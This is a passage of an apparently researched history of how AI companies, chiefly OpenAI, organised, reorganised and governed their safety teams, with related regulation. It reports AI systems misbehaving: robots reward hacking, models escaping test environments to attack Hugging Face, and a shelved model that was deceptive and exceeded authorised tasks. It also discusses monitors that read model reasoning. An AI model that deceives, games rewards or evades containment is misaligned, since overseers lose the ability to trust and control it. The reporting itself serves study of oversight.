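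"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" used an imaginary office-cleaning robot to explain five safety problems. The robot might knock over a vase while taking the quickest route across the room (a negative side effect). If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it might switch off its own camera (*reward hacking*). It should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones, and it cannot ask the owner about every object, so its designers need a way to supervise it with few answers from the owner (*scalable oversight*). It should experiment with mopping without putting a wet mop into an electrical socket. It should also notice that habits it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

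The obvious solutions often fail. If the designers penalize the robot for any change to the room, it will try to stop people from moving the furniture. The designers could instead penalize only differences from how the room would have looked if the robot had done nothing. That works better, but doing nothing is not always safe, for example when the robot is already holding a heavy box.

The paper turned a worry about the distant future into experiments that an engineer could run and publish at work. Like the ethics workers' later appeals to product quality, it left out problems that did not fit the accepted vocabulary. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the five problems with real cases and found that their definitions missed much of what went wrong. It called for a wider view that includes the people and organizations around a system.

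DeepMind soon built some of these problems into games. In 2017 its researchers tested two standard learning programs in eight tiny worlds made of squares. Each world had a score that the program could see and a hidden score for what the designers wanted. In one, the shortest path to the goal pushed a box into a corner, where nobody could get it out. Neither program solved the set satisfactorily. Meyer (2017), in *Alphabet's DeepMind Is Using Games to Discover If Artificial Intelligence Can Break*, described the project as a test of whether AIs can learn to cheat.

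### OpenAI's first safety team and its Charter

OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose founders included Sam Altman and Musk, and safety was part of its stated purpose. Dario Amodei, a lead author on *Concrete Problems*, joined from Google in 2016 and led its safety research. Paul Christiano, another of the paper's six authors, followed in 2017. That year, they and colleagues at DeepMind published a method for training an AI system when nobody can write down exactly what it should do. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second program learns to predict these choices and uses its predictions to score the system's behaviour, and the system trains to earn high scores. With about 900 such choices, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. They also saw reward hacking when a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place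 its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be holding it.

The team was closely involved in the rest of OpenAI's research. Amodei became vice president of research and helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the company's first large language models. Few heads of safety at technology companies have had as much say over what their company built. But the team was not independent, because it was checking systems it had helped create.

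OpenAI first published its Charter in April 2018 (Willison, 2026). In it, the company said that its primary duty was to humanity and that it feared the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project that came close to AGI first. This would typically apply if the project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

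In the Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival under certain conditions, but it named nobody to decide whether those conditions had been met. OpenAI could therefore keep competing by judging almost any rival not safety-conscious enough. It also argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI itself, because advocating for safety would not be enough. This gave its safety researchers a reason to help build more powerful models, but the Charter set out no procedure for halting one.

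In April 2026 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published a statement titled *Our principles*. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (2026) contrasts the Charter's duty to humanity with the statement's emphasis on giving everyone access to AI and on society adapting to each new level of capability.

### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue almost any passage of text in a plausible style. AI researchers usually published their models in full, but OpenAI withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and released one less than a tenth of that size. It feared that people would use the full version to produce fake news, spam and abuse, or to impersonate others. OpenAI had predicted in its Charter that safety concerns would reduce what it published,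 and this was the first prominent case.

OpenAI released larger versions in May and August while it and several partners looked for signs of misuse. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate how credible they found text from each version. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, only slightly higher than the next largest. OpenAI released the full model in November, saying it had found no strong evidence of misuse so far.

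Many researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger to get attention and had made it harder for universities to study the model. The delay also could not keep others from obtaining the full model for long. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University released a copy they had built with about $50,000 worth of computing. The absence of misuse does not show whether OpenAI was too cautious, because the delay may have helped prevent misuse, or the model may have been too weak to be useful to propagandists.

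The more important change for the safety function was that OpenAI had altered GPT-2's release because of a hypothetical harm that researchers and policy staff had argued about. This was an easy test of their authority, though, because GPT-2 was not for sale and the decision lost the company no revenue. In 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers and charged customers to use it. This let the company cut off abusers and also gave it a business, so it is hard to say how much safety influenced the decision.

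### The departures that led to Anthropic

In December 2020 OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei and a handful of colleagues were leaving. It said they planned a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. The group included his sister Daniela Amodei, who had been vice president of safety and policy, the policy director Jack Clark, and several of the researchers behind GPT-3. In May 2021 their new company, Anthropic, announced that it had raised $124 million. Christiano left OpenAI in early 2021 and founded a nonprofit research group.

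Dario Amodei has said in interviews that Anthropic's founders believed models would keep improving as companies trained them with more computing power, and that this made it necessary to work on safety at the same time. They wanted to act on these beliefs with people they trusted, and he thought it unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision. Press reports in 2021 traced their departure from OpenAI to its commercial turn after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. Amodei later denied that he had left over the Microsoft deal. The journalists Karen Hao and Keach Hagey, in their histories of OpenAI, also cite personal conflicts, including a struggle with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, over the language model work.

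These explanations overlap, because a dispute about who leads a project is also a dispute about safety if each side believes the other would be careless with it. The founders probably described their beliefs accurately, but they said little about what OpenAI had done to lose their trust. Departing executives have legal and personal reasons to be vague about that.

Google's ethics researchers could protest decisions they disagreed with, but the company continued to develop language models without them. Anthropic's founders were among the few people who knew how to build such models, so when they disagreed with OpenAI, they could seek investment for a company of their own. Anthropic soon faced the same pressures as Google and OpenAI. It began selling access to its Claude models in March 2023, and in September it published a scaling policy that required stronger safeguards for more capable models.

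### Products bring in trust and safety

OpenAI's researchers had expected people to misuse language models mainly for political disinformation. Once customers could pay for GPT-3, the abuse the company found was much more ordinary. In a review of what it had learned, it mentioned spam for dubious medical products and role-playing of racist fantasies. In 2021 it discovered that some players of AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on its models, were producing sexual stories about children. These problems were familiar to people who had worked at Tripod or Facebook, and handling them required rules, reviewers and a way to close accounts.

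In February 2022 OpenAI hired Dave Willner, who had written Facebook's first detailed rulebook, to lead trust and safety. Two months later the company introduced DALL·E 2, which makes pictures from written requests, and in November it released ChatGPT. Willner's team had to decide what to prohibit in generated text and pictures, as his old team had done for Facebook posts. Unlike Facebook, OpenAI could also train the model to refuse requests, so that some prohibited material would never be produced. Willner left in July 2023, saying he could not combine the job with raising young children.

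OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint deployment safety board, which was supposed to approve powerful models before the companies released them. In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode to the *New York Times* in 2024. Microsoft at first denied it, then confirmed after the article appeared that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

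Hagey reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit had similar trouble finding out what the safety board had approved. By her account, Altman told them in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had cleared three contested additions to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, asked for the documents and found that it had cleared only one. The directors dismissed Altman in November 2023 and he returned within days, so people on both sides have reasons to shape the story. Microsoft's admission is stronger evidence because it was against the company's interest. The safety board could apparently refuse permission, but a product group could start a test without asking for it, which is another case of policy–practice decoupling.

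### Preparedness, and work on future systems

By the middle of 2023 OpenAI had a department that dealt with abuse of its products and had just created the Superalignment group to study how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. Neither was responsible for finding out whether the next model would be dangerous. In October the company announced a Preparedness team to do this, under Aleksander Madry, a professor on leave from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The team would test new models for their ability to persuade individuals, carry out cyberattacks, help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and copy themselves and keep running without human help. It would also write a policy linking the test results to safeguards.

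The three jobs differ in how they address biological risks. If a ChatGPT user asks how to grow a dangerous virus, the product safety staff want the model to refuse, and they can measure how often it does. The Preparedness team removes the refusals and assesses how much the model would help a determined person, since an attacker may find a way around them. A researcher working on future systems may study a harder case, in which a model is better at biology than any of its testers and could give a subtly false answer that they wouldn't notice. The product staff need a result before the launch date, while the researcher may need years and may never find a solution.

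DeepMind made a similar division. Its Alignment team studied how to prevent an AI system from knowingly acting against its designers' wishes. Its Scalable Alignment team worked on making systems do what people want even when people find that hard to judge, according to *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams*. *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring* explains that the two later became one AGI Safety and Alignment Team. The team grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024, to between 30 and 50 people depending on who is counted, according to *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*. A separate team, Gemini Safety, trained Google's current models to behave safely. Both teams belonged to the same department under Anca Dragan.

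Companies have practical reasons to put safety and product work together. Methods often move between them. OpenAI used the technique from the backflip experiment to make language models follow instructions, and it became a central part of ChatGPT. Safety researchers also need the newest models, which usually only the product organization can afford to train. OpenAI said in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. Tests for dangerous abilities are also of little use unless someone can add safeguards when a model fails them.

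A safety department risks letting the launch schedule determine its work. In 2024, a member of the DeepMind group explained why it did not concentrate on defences that it could test on current products. The team member said that most such work had little to do with the problems of AGI, and guessed that doing only that work would slow the group's research about tenfold. The group had generally avoided Gemini's immediate priorities because they took so much effort and seemed a poor guide to later risks.

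The team has since changed its mind. Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the team now works closely with the Gemini teams to put its safety projects into production. They think today's models are probably similar enough to the systems that will speed up AI research for much of the work to carry over, and that there may not be time to wait for better ones to study.

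## OpenAI's repeated reorganizations of its safety teams, 2023 to 2026

While Google DeepMind's safety group grew, OpenAI kept reorganizing its own. Between May 2024 and February 2026, OpenAI closed three teams concerned with advanced AI, and in August 2026 it denied having closed a fourth. The teams had similar names but quite different jobs.

| Team | Job | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Research on controlling AI much smarter than people | Began in July 2023; OpenAI closed it in May 2024 |
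| Preparedness | Testing new models for catastrophic risks | Began in October 2023; OpenAI divided its work by subject in July 2026 |
| AGI Readiness | Advising on how ready OpenAI and the world were for AGI | OpenAI closed it in October 2024 |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting the company's mission | Began in September 2024; OpenAI had closed it by February 2026 |
| Safety Systems | Making models safe to release | Still exists; has answered to a vice president of research and safety since July 2026 |

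Part of this structure dates from July 2023, when Dave Willner left as head of trust and safety. OpenAI gave up looking for a successor and replaced the division with Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness, according to The Information's report, as summarized in Techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups* (2023). Only Safety Systems focused mainly on products already in use, so it probably inherited most of the everyday work on abuse.

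### The promise of 20% of computing power

Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI cofounder and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, a longtime safety researcher, led Superalignment. When OpenAI announced the team, it admitted that it did not know how to control a superintelligent AI. It promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The team needed this computing power for its experiments. In one, published in December 2023, researchers used a weaker model to control a stronger one.

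*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team, who all said it never got anything close to 20%. OpenAI gave the team a share of the ordinary computing budget, which executives reassessed every quarter. Teams could request extra capacity for new projects between budgets, but executives routinely refused Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

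The wording of the promise was ambiguous. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. If OpenAI had 100,000 chips in July 2023, the promise could have meant 20,000 chips in each of the four years, or 5,000 chips a year, which adds up to 20% over four years. It could even have meant 1,000 or 2,000 chips a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year.

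The *New Yorker* later put the team's share at 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, according to the summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. The promise was a share of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, so the two figures may not be directly comparable. If OpenAI's computing power had doubled by the time of the estimate, 2% of the new total would equal 4% of the old one, still far below the promised fifth and slightly below even 5% a year.

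OpenAI could defend itself only with the third reading, under which most of the computing power was not yet due when OpenAI closed the team, ten months into the four years. But a company that planned to deliver most of the computing power in the last year would be very unlikely to close the team that was meant to receive it.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some probably had grievances. They also had reason to keep quiet, because OpenAI required departing employees to sign agreements that let it take back their vested shares if they criticized the company. Chief executive Sam Altman said he had not known about this term, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. Leike made the complaint about computing power publicly, under his own name. His statement and the six consistent accounts make it very likely that the team got much less of it than OpenAI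 had led people to expect.

### The board crisis and Leike's resignation

On November 17, 2023, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, as Fortune (2023) reported. Sutskever, one of the directors, voted for the dismissal and gave Altman the news, but after the staff rebelled he said he deeply regretted his part in it. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever left the board. The directors had the formal authority to remove the chief executive, but they could not make the decision last without the employees' support.

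Sutskever never returned to work at OpenAI, although he did not formally leave until the following May. Five of Kahn's sources said that Superalignment's trouble getting computing power grew worse after the crisis, while another said that the team had had this trouble from the start. Both accounts may be right. According to the sources, Sutskever had been the only member of the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its share. AI ethics workers at other companies had also depended on personal influence, but Superalignment needed it even though, unlike them, it had a public promise from its employer to cite.

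Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure. He had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities. He wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind". He ended his posts by urging OpenAI's employees to change its culture themselves (Goldman, 2024). OpenAI then told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was closing the team and moving them to other jobs. Goldman cited a Bloomberg report that their work would become part of broader research.

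Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and said they wanted "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing, with much more emphasis on models then in development than on theories about controlling later ones. This was a reasonable approach to safety research, and many people at other laboratories agreed with it. But it changed the mission of Superalignment, which OpenAI had created to work on systems that did not yet exist.

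More researchers left that summer, including John Schulman, another cofounder. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had once worked on AGI safety at OpenAI and that about 16 remained by August. This is a critic's estimate, since Kokotajlo had quit in April because he no longer trusted the company's leaders, but the many named departures make a large decline plausible.

### The board's safety committee

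Less than two weeks after closing Superalignment, OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee to advise the full board on critical safety decisions. Its first task was to evaluate the company's processes over 90 days. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, reported that the committee's directors were Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. The other five members were OpenAI staff, according to the newsletter Obsolete. Six of the nine members therefore worked at OpenAI, including Altman, the chief executive whose decisions the committee had to examine.

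In September 2024 OpenAI announced that Zico Kolter, a director and a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair the committee and that Altman was no longer a member. A spokesperson later declined to say why Altman had left. The change made the committee much more independent, since its chair's main career was outside OpenAI. The staff members with safety jobs soon moved on, and by April 2025 only the head of security and the chief scientist still held the same or similar posts.

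That month, the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* described how the company should make safety decisions. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's committee oversees the decision. The document did not name the group's members. A spokesperson told Obsolete that its chair was Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, and that the group's leadership would rotate every year to bring in new perspectives.

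Rotating the chair may also affect the group's independence. A chair with a one-year term has less to lose by objecting, because the post will end anyway. But the chair will then need another job at OpenAI, possibly under an executive whose launch the group opposed.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years. OpenAI closed his team and moved its members to other departments. He wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI. He said he left partly because of limits on what he could publish, and that he expected to speak more freely outside the company. In 2020, Google had similarly restricted what its Ethical AI researchers could publish.

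The next team that OpenAI closed was Mission Alignment. Altman had announced it in September 2024, four months after closing Superalignment, with Joshua Achiam as its leader. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* says the team was meant to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. Data Phoenix reported that OpenAI called it "a support function" that helped employees and the public understand the mission. This stated purpose does not support the description of the team in some sources as a continuation of Superalignment, such as TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, which calls it "Superalignment's successor".

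Data Phoenix reports that the team was also supposed to keep the company's internal operations consistent with its mission. That could be a check on management, but it is a different job from research on how to control an AI system. In Superalignment's name, "alignment" meant that a machine behaves as people want, but in this team's name it meant that the company follows its stated aims.

By February 2026 OpenAI had closed Mission Alignment and moved its seven employees to other teams. Achiam became "chief futurist", a job studying how AI would change the world, and had left the company by August. With the closure, OpenAI lost a small group that had some responsibility for asking whether the company was keeping to its purpose. Critics who count Mission Alignment as a dissolved safety research team overstate how much research was lost.

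### Preparedness changes leaders

The Preparedness team had at least three heads in less than three years. In July 2024, OpenAI moved the first head, Aleksander Madry, from the post to research on AI reasoning without a public announcement. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Madry had at one point been the only person with a safety role "who was empowered at all".

Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over the preparedness team. In April 2025 he announced that he had become an intern on a healthcare team three weeks earlier because he wanted to return to writing code. His announcement did not suggest a dispute. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work, including evaluations and safeguards, while the Safety Advisory Group handled governance. OpenAI had therefore spread the team's work across other groups more than a year before the Financial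 Times reported that it had disbanded the team.

OpenAI published the second version of the framework shortly after Obsolete asked about Candela. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was happy to see an update but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". OpenAI had dropped an earlier promise to test versions of its models that had been given extra training in dangerous subjects such as bioengineering. These tests show what an attacker might achieve by training a model further, so dropping them could make a model seem safer without changing it.

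Another former employee told Obsolete that safety information was so divided inside OpenAI that it was hard to know what the company had promised, whether it had kept those promises and who was responsible. Repeated reorganizations tend to cause this problem, because when a team makes a promise and is then split among four departments, each department may assume that another is keeping it.

In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness. He had the post for about five months.

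### One vice president for research and safety

Johannes Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and became head of Safety Systems in 2024. He left in July 2026 as the company reorganized again. Chief research officer Mark Chen told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of Safety Systems. TNW counted this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organization under a research leader.

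Chen wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Brockman later gave a similar reason, saying that more capable technology needed stronger safeguards and that the company wanted "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

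OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, at a valuation of perhaps $1 trillion. Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT, though neither Chen nor Brockman described safety as a side quest. OpenAI therefore had commercial reasons to simplify its organization, and these may have influenced the change as much as the arguments about safety did.

### Whether OpenAI disbanded Preparedness

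In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. Weeks earlier, OpenAI models had escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI denied the report, saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," but the *Financial Times* did not withdraw it. OpenAI also said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain.

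The two accounts agree on most of the facts. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), updated to include OpenAI's denial, notes that nobody disputes the new arrangement, in which senior staff in existing teams took charge of separate subjects. Nobody appears to have lost a job, and Scandinaro moved to work on the implications of AI systems that improve themselves. The dispute is about whether people who share a subject and a senior manager, but no longer have their own team leader, are still a team. Facebook and its critics had argued over much the same question when the company broke up its civic integrity team in 2020.

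The five questions about reporting, authority, resources, voice and mission give a more useful answer than the word "disbanded".

The subject leaders report to Jain, and the safety teams report to Glaese, who is also responsible for research. OpenAI named Jain as the person in charge only after the *Financial Times* published its report. This is a weaker position than reporting to the board or to an executive who does not also have to finish a model, but Jain is still a manager whose main job is safety.

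OpenAI has not published any rule allowing the subject leaders to stop a launch by themselves. Under the 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can reject. The reorganization did not change that rule, but it removed a team leader who could have argued for a delay based on all the test results together.

Little is publicly known about who controls the leaders' staff, money and computing power. Glaese presumably has a large say, because the safety teams are in her organization. McGrew also worked in research management when he relayed the refusals to Superalignment, so the old arrangement had not protected safety researchers from this problem either.

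Safety staff may be able to reach the directors through the board's committee, but nothing public shows how often the subject leaders do so. The public had even less contact with these leaders, and TNW complained that OpenAI had not named them. When Preparedness had a named head, regulators and reporters at least knew whom to ask.

Each person's mission has narrowed, although the list of subjects is much the same. One leader studies cyberattacks, another biological and chemical weapons, and another self-improvement. A model might be slightly too weak to cause alarm in any one subject, but still able to use its hacking skills to steal computing power and then improve itself. Someone has to put the three results together. Jain or the Safety Advisory Group could do this, but both have many other duties, while it would have been the main part of the job for a head of Preparedness.

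The work therefore continued under named managers, as OpenAI said, but no longer had a distinct team, as the *Financial Times* reported. Public evidence suggests that the work became less independent, while its formal authority stayed roughly the same.

### Integration and separation

Chen argues for integration mainly because of timing. If testers discover early in training that a model lies about whether it has finished a task, engineers can still change what the training rewards. If the testers discover this a week before launch, the company has to delay the product, add a hurried safeguard or release it anyway. AI ethics workers had the same problem when product teams asked for their reviews late.

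A central team can also become a place where warnings are "filed rather than acted on", as TNW put it. Its members assess the model while other people build it, and the builders may not read the assessment carefully. Microsoft gave similar reasons for moving its security staff into engineering in 2014.

According to TNW, critics of the new structure argue that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product. A manager responsible for both safety and research may want a safe model but also has to finish it on time. When safety staff recommend a delay, that manager can settle the disagreement privately, and senior executives may never hear about it. If safety has its own executive, the disagreement is more likely to reach the chief executive or the board.

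Integration should help most while engineers are shaping a model, and separation when the company is deciding whether to release it. A company could have both, as Microsoft did with security advisers who worked alongside each product group but belonged to a central team. OpenAI moved the reporting line as well as the work, but Chen's argument about timing is a reason only for moving the work.

The events of that summer are also evidence against the old arrangement, in which Preparedness was a separate team. According to TNW, the escaped models acted for months before anyone caught them. OpenAI admitted that it had concentrated its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous, and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. Containing models during research may not have been Preparedness's job, but the team had a broad mission to anticipate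 catastrophic risks and did not prevent this incident.

### Pauses in training

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its framework. By August 18 it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this kind of training, a model tries tasks and software rewards it for good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold and that the new security work had come at "great cost".

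The April 2025 framework already required safeguards during the development of any model at the Critical level, even if OpenAI did not plan to release it. This rule still applied after Candela and Scandinaro left their posts. A written rule can outlast the team responsible for it if someone still runs the tests and reports unwelcome results.

OpenAI also set up a procedure for pausing work. Automated monitors watch models during training and testing, and alert the safety, security and research teams when they find a likely breach of an important security boundary. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Fortune (2026) noted that the monitors rely partly on a model's written reasoning, which research has shown does not always reflect the model's real motives. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company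 had designed its training to reduce this risk.

Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, work stops unless the teams can show that an alarm is false, whereas engineers at Microsoft in 2001 could ignore a reported flaw until someone proved that it was serious. But the research team is one of the three teams that decide, and OpenAI has not said what happens if the research team believes an alarm is false and the safety team disagrees. A separate reporting line would matter in such a disagreement.

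The monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run. OpenAI promised Superalignment the same percentage, but of a different total. OpenAI now uses a lot of computing power to monitor its current models, but this does little to show how to control much more capable ones, which was the problem it gave Superalignment.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models a second time, from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. By November 18, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company ran its most advanced training without live internet access. A central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

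Both pauses delayed OpenAI's work during a close race with Anthropic, so they are good evidence that OpenAI could stop work over safety concerns under the new structure. They are weaker evidence about the safety teams' own authority, because OpenAI has not said who made the August decision and both pauses came after incidents that senior executives could hardly ignore. It is harder to stop work over a worrying test result before anything has gone wrong.

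### The shelved model and safety cases

OpenAI came closer to such a decision in late September, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that Jain said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorized.

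This is the best evidence for Chen's side. Two months after the safety teams came under a research executive, the company gave up a planned product because of test results, and the head of safety publicly explained the decision. But OpenAI had already released other Astra models in September, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the decision probably cost it weeks of sales rather than a whole generation of products. The company was also under intense scrutiny. A separate safety team might have stopped the model too, and nothing public shows whether integration helped testers find the fault earlier.

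On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument about the risk of an activity, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability makes a model's behaviour harder to predict. By November it had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and again before release.

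Suppose a team wants to continue training a model that can write and run its own code. The team's safety case might claim that the model cannot reach the internet and cite tests of the barriers around it. A reviewer then has to look for what the tests missed. If the team's own manager approves the case, the team's confidence may go untested. A reviewer from a separate team would be freer to reject it. Safety cases therefore make independence more valuable and integration useful, because the people who know the system best have to supply the evidence.

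OpenAI's record of publishing its assessments is less encouraging. In early September, it said that an upcoming model was so capable that it needed additional safety measures before launch (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says Upcoming Model Is So Capable It Requires Stronger Guardrails*, 2026). Less than two weeks later, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing Astra models without the risk assessments it had promised to publish, including one on loss of control (Forlini, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026). If the group is right, this is policy–practice decoupling, although OpenAI may have carried out the assessments and failed only to publish them.

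### Three dismissals and employees' fears

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and that talking to METR was part of his job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

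Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because neither the investigation nor the messages are public. A company has to protect some information even from evaluators it works with, and a researcher can break a reasonable rule for a good purpose. The effect on other employees depends only partly on who is right. The three wrote that they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Colleagues who do not know exactly what the three did wrong may decide it is safest to tell outside evaluators less. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other embedded evaluators, which may clarify what staff can share.

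The dismissals are only partly an argument against integration, because a separate safety department would have had the same confidentiality rules and chief executive. It might have given the researchers a senior manager with more reason to defend their contacts with METR, but a written rule on what they could tell an evaluator would have protected them better.

Later that month Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, November 2026). Some thought the problem could be solved, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Those models would then not go through launch review, on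 which most safety teams' authority depends. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) in some cases covers models used only internally, where the risk is that a model will get around the people and systems overseeing it.

The report relies on employees' private opinions and does not say how many of them worked on safety or had seen the test results. The fears are also hard to blame on OpenAI's reorganizations, because employees at Anthropic had them too.

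## Laws that require safety roles and protect them, 2019 to 2026

OpenAI could rearrange its safety teams so often partly because few laws specified how an AI company must organize them. Regulators have usually told companies what they must not do and let them decide who checks compliance. Privacy was an early exception. German law has required many companies to appoint a data protection officer since 1977, and in 2019 a US regulator redesigned part of Facebook's management.

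### Facebook's privacy committee

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had broken an earlier order by deceiving users about who could get their data. The company also accepted a 20-year order on how it would make privacy decisions. A federal court approved the order in April 2020.

The order created a privacy committee of independent directors, whom only a supermajority of the board can dismiss. The committee approves the compliance officers who run the privacy program, and only the committee can remove them. The FTC (2019) stressed that neither chief executive Mark Zuckerberg nor any other employee can do so. Alex Stamos had no such protection when Facebook dispersed his security staff the year before.

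Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must separately certify to the FTC every quarter that the program meets the order's requirements, so an officer who thinks the program is failing cannot rely on the chief executive's certification. A false certification can bring civil and criminal penalties. Facebook must also review every new or modified product for privacy before launch and document its decisions. An outside assessor gathers its own evidence and reports to the committee every quarter, and the FTC can remove the assessor.

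The commissioners approved the settlement by three votes to two. Rohit Chopra dissented, objecting that it left in place the advertising business that rewarded Facebook for collecting data. In May 2023 the FTC accused the company, by then called Meta, of violating the order, and said the assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in the privacy program. Meta called the accusation a political stunt. If the FTC was right, the independent assessor had identified the program's problems, but three years of mandatory committees, certifications and reviews had not made the program adequate.

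### Compliance heads at the largest platforms

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, contains what Peers (2026) describes as a special regime for the biggest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. This regime began to apply to the first of them in August 2023. Article 41 requires each company to have a compliance function that is independent of its operations.

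The head of this function reports directly to the company's management body and may warn it about systemic risks or violations of the act. The company cannot remove the head without that body's prior approval, according to the text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. A head of product who dislikes a warning about a new feature therefore cannot dismiss the person who gave it unless the management body agrees.

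Article 41 gives compliance officers less protection against top management than they have at Facebook. Independent directors at Facebook decide whether to remove a compliance officer, while Article 41 gives that decision to the same body that receives the officer's warnings, and its members may include executives. For an American company, that body may be the management of a European subsidiary, which has little say over products designed in California.

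No public case has yet tested Article 41. In December 2025 the European Commission issued its first fine under the act, €120 million against X, over the site's paid checkmarks, advertising records and researchers' access to data, not over Musk's cuts to safety staff.

### The EU's code for general-purpose AI

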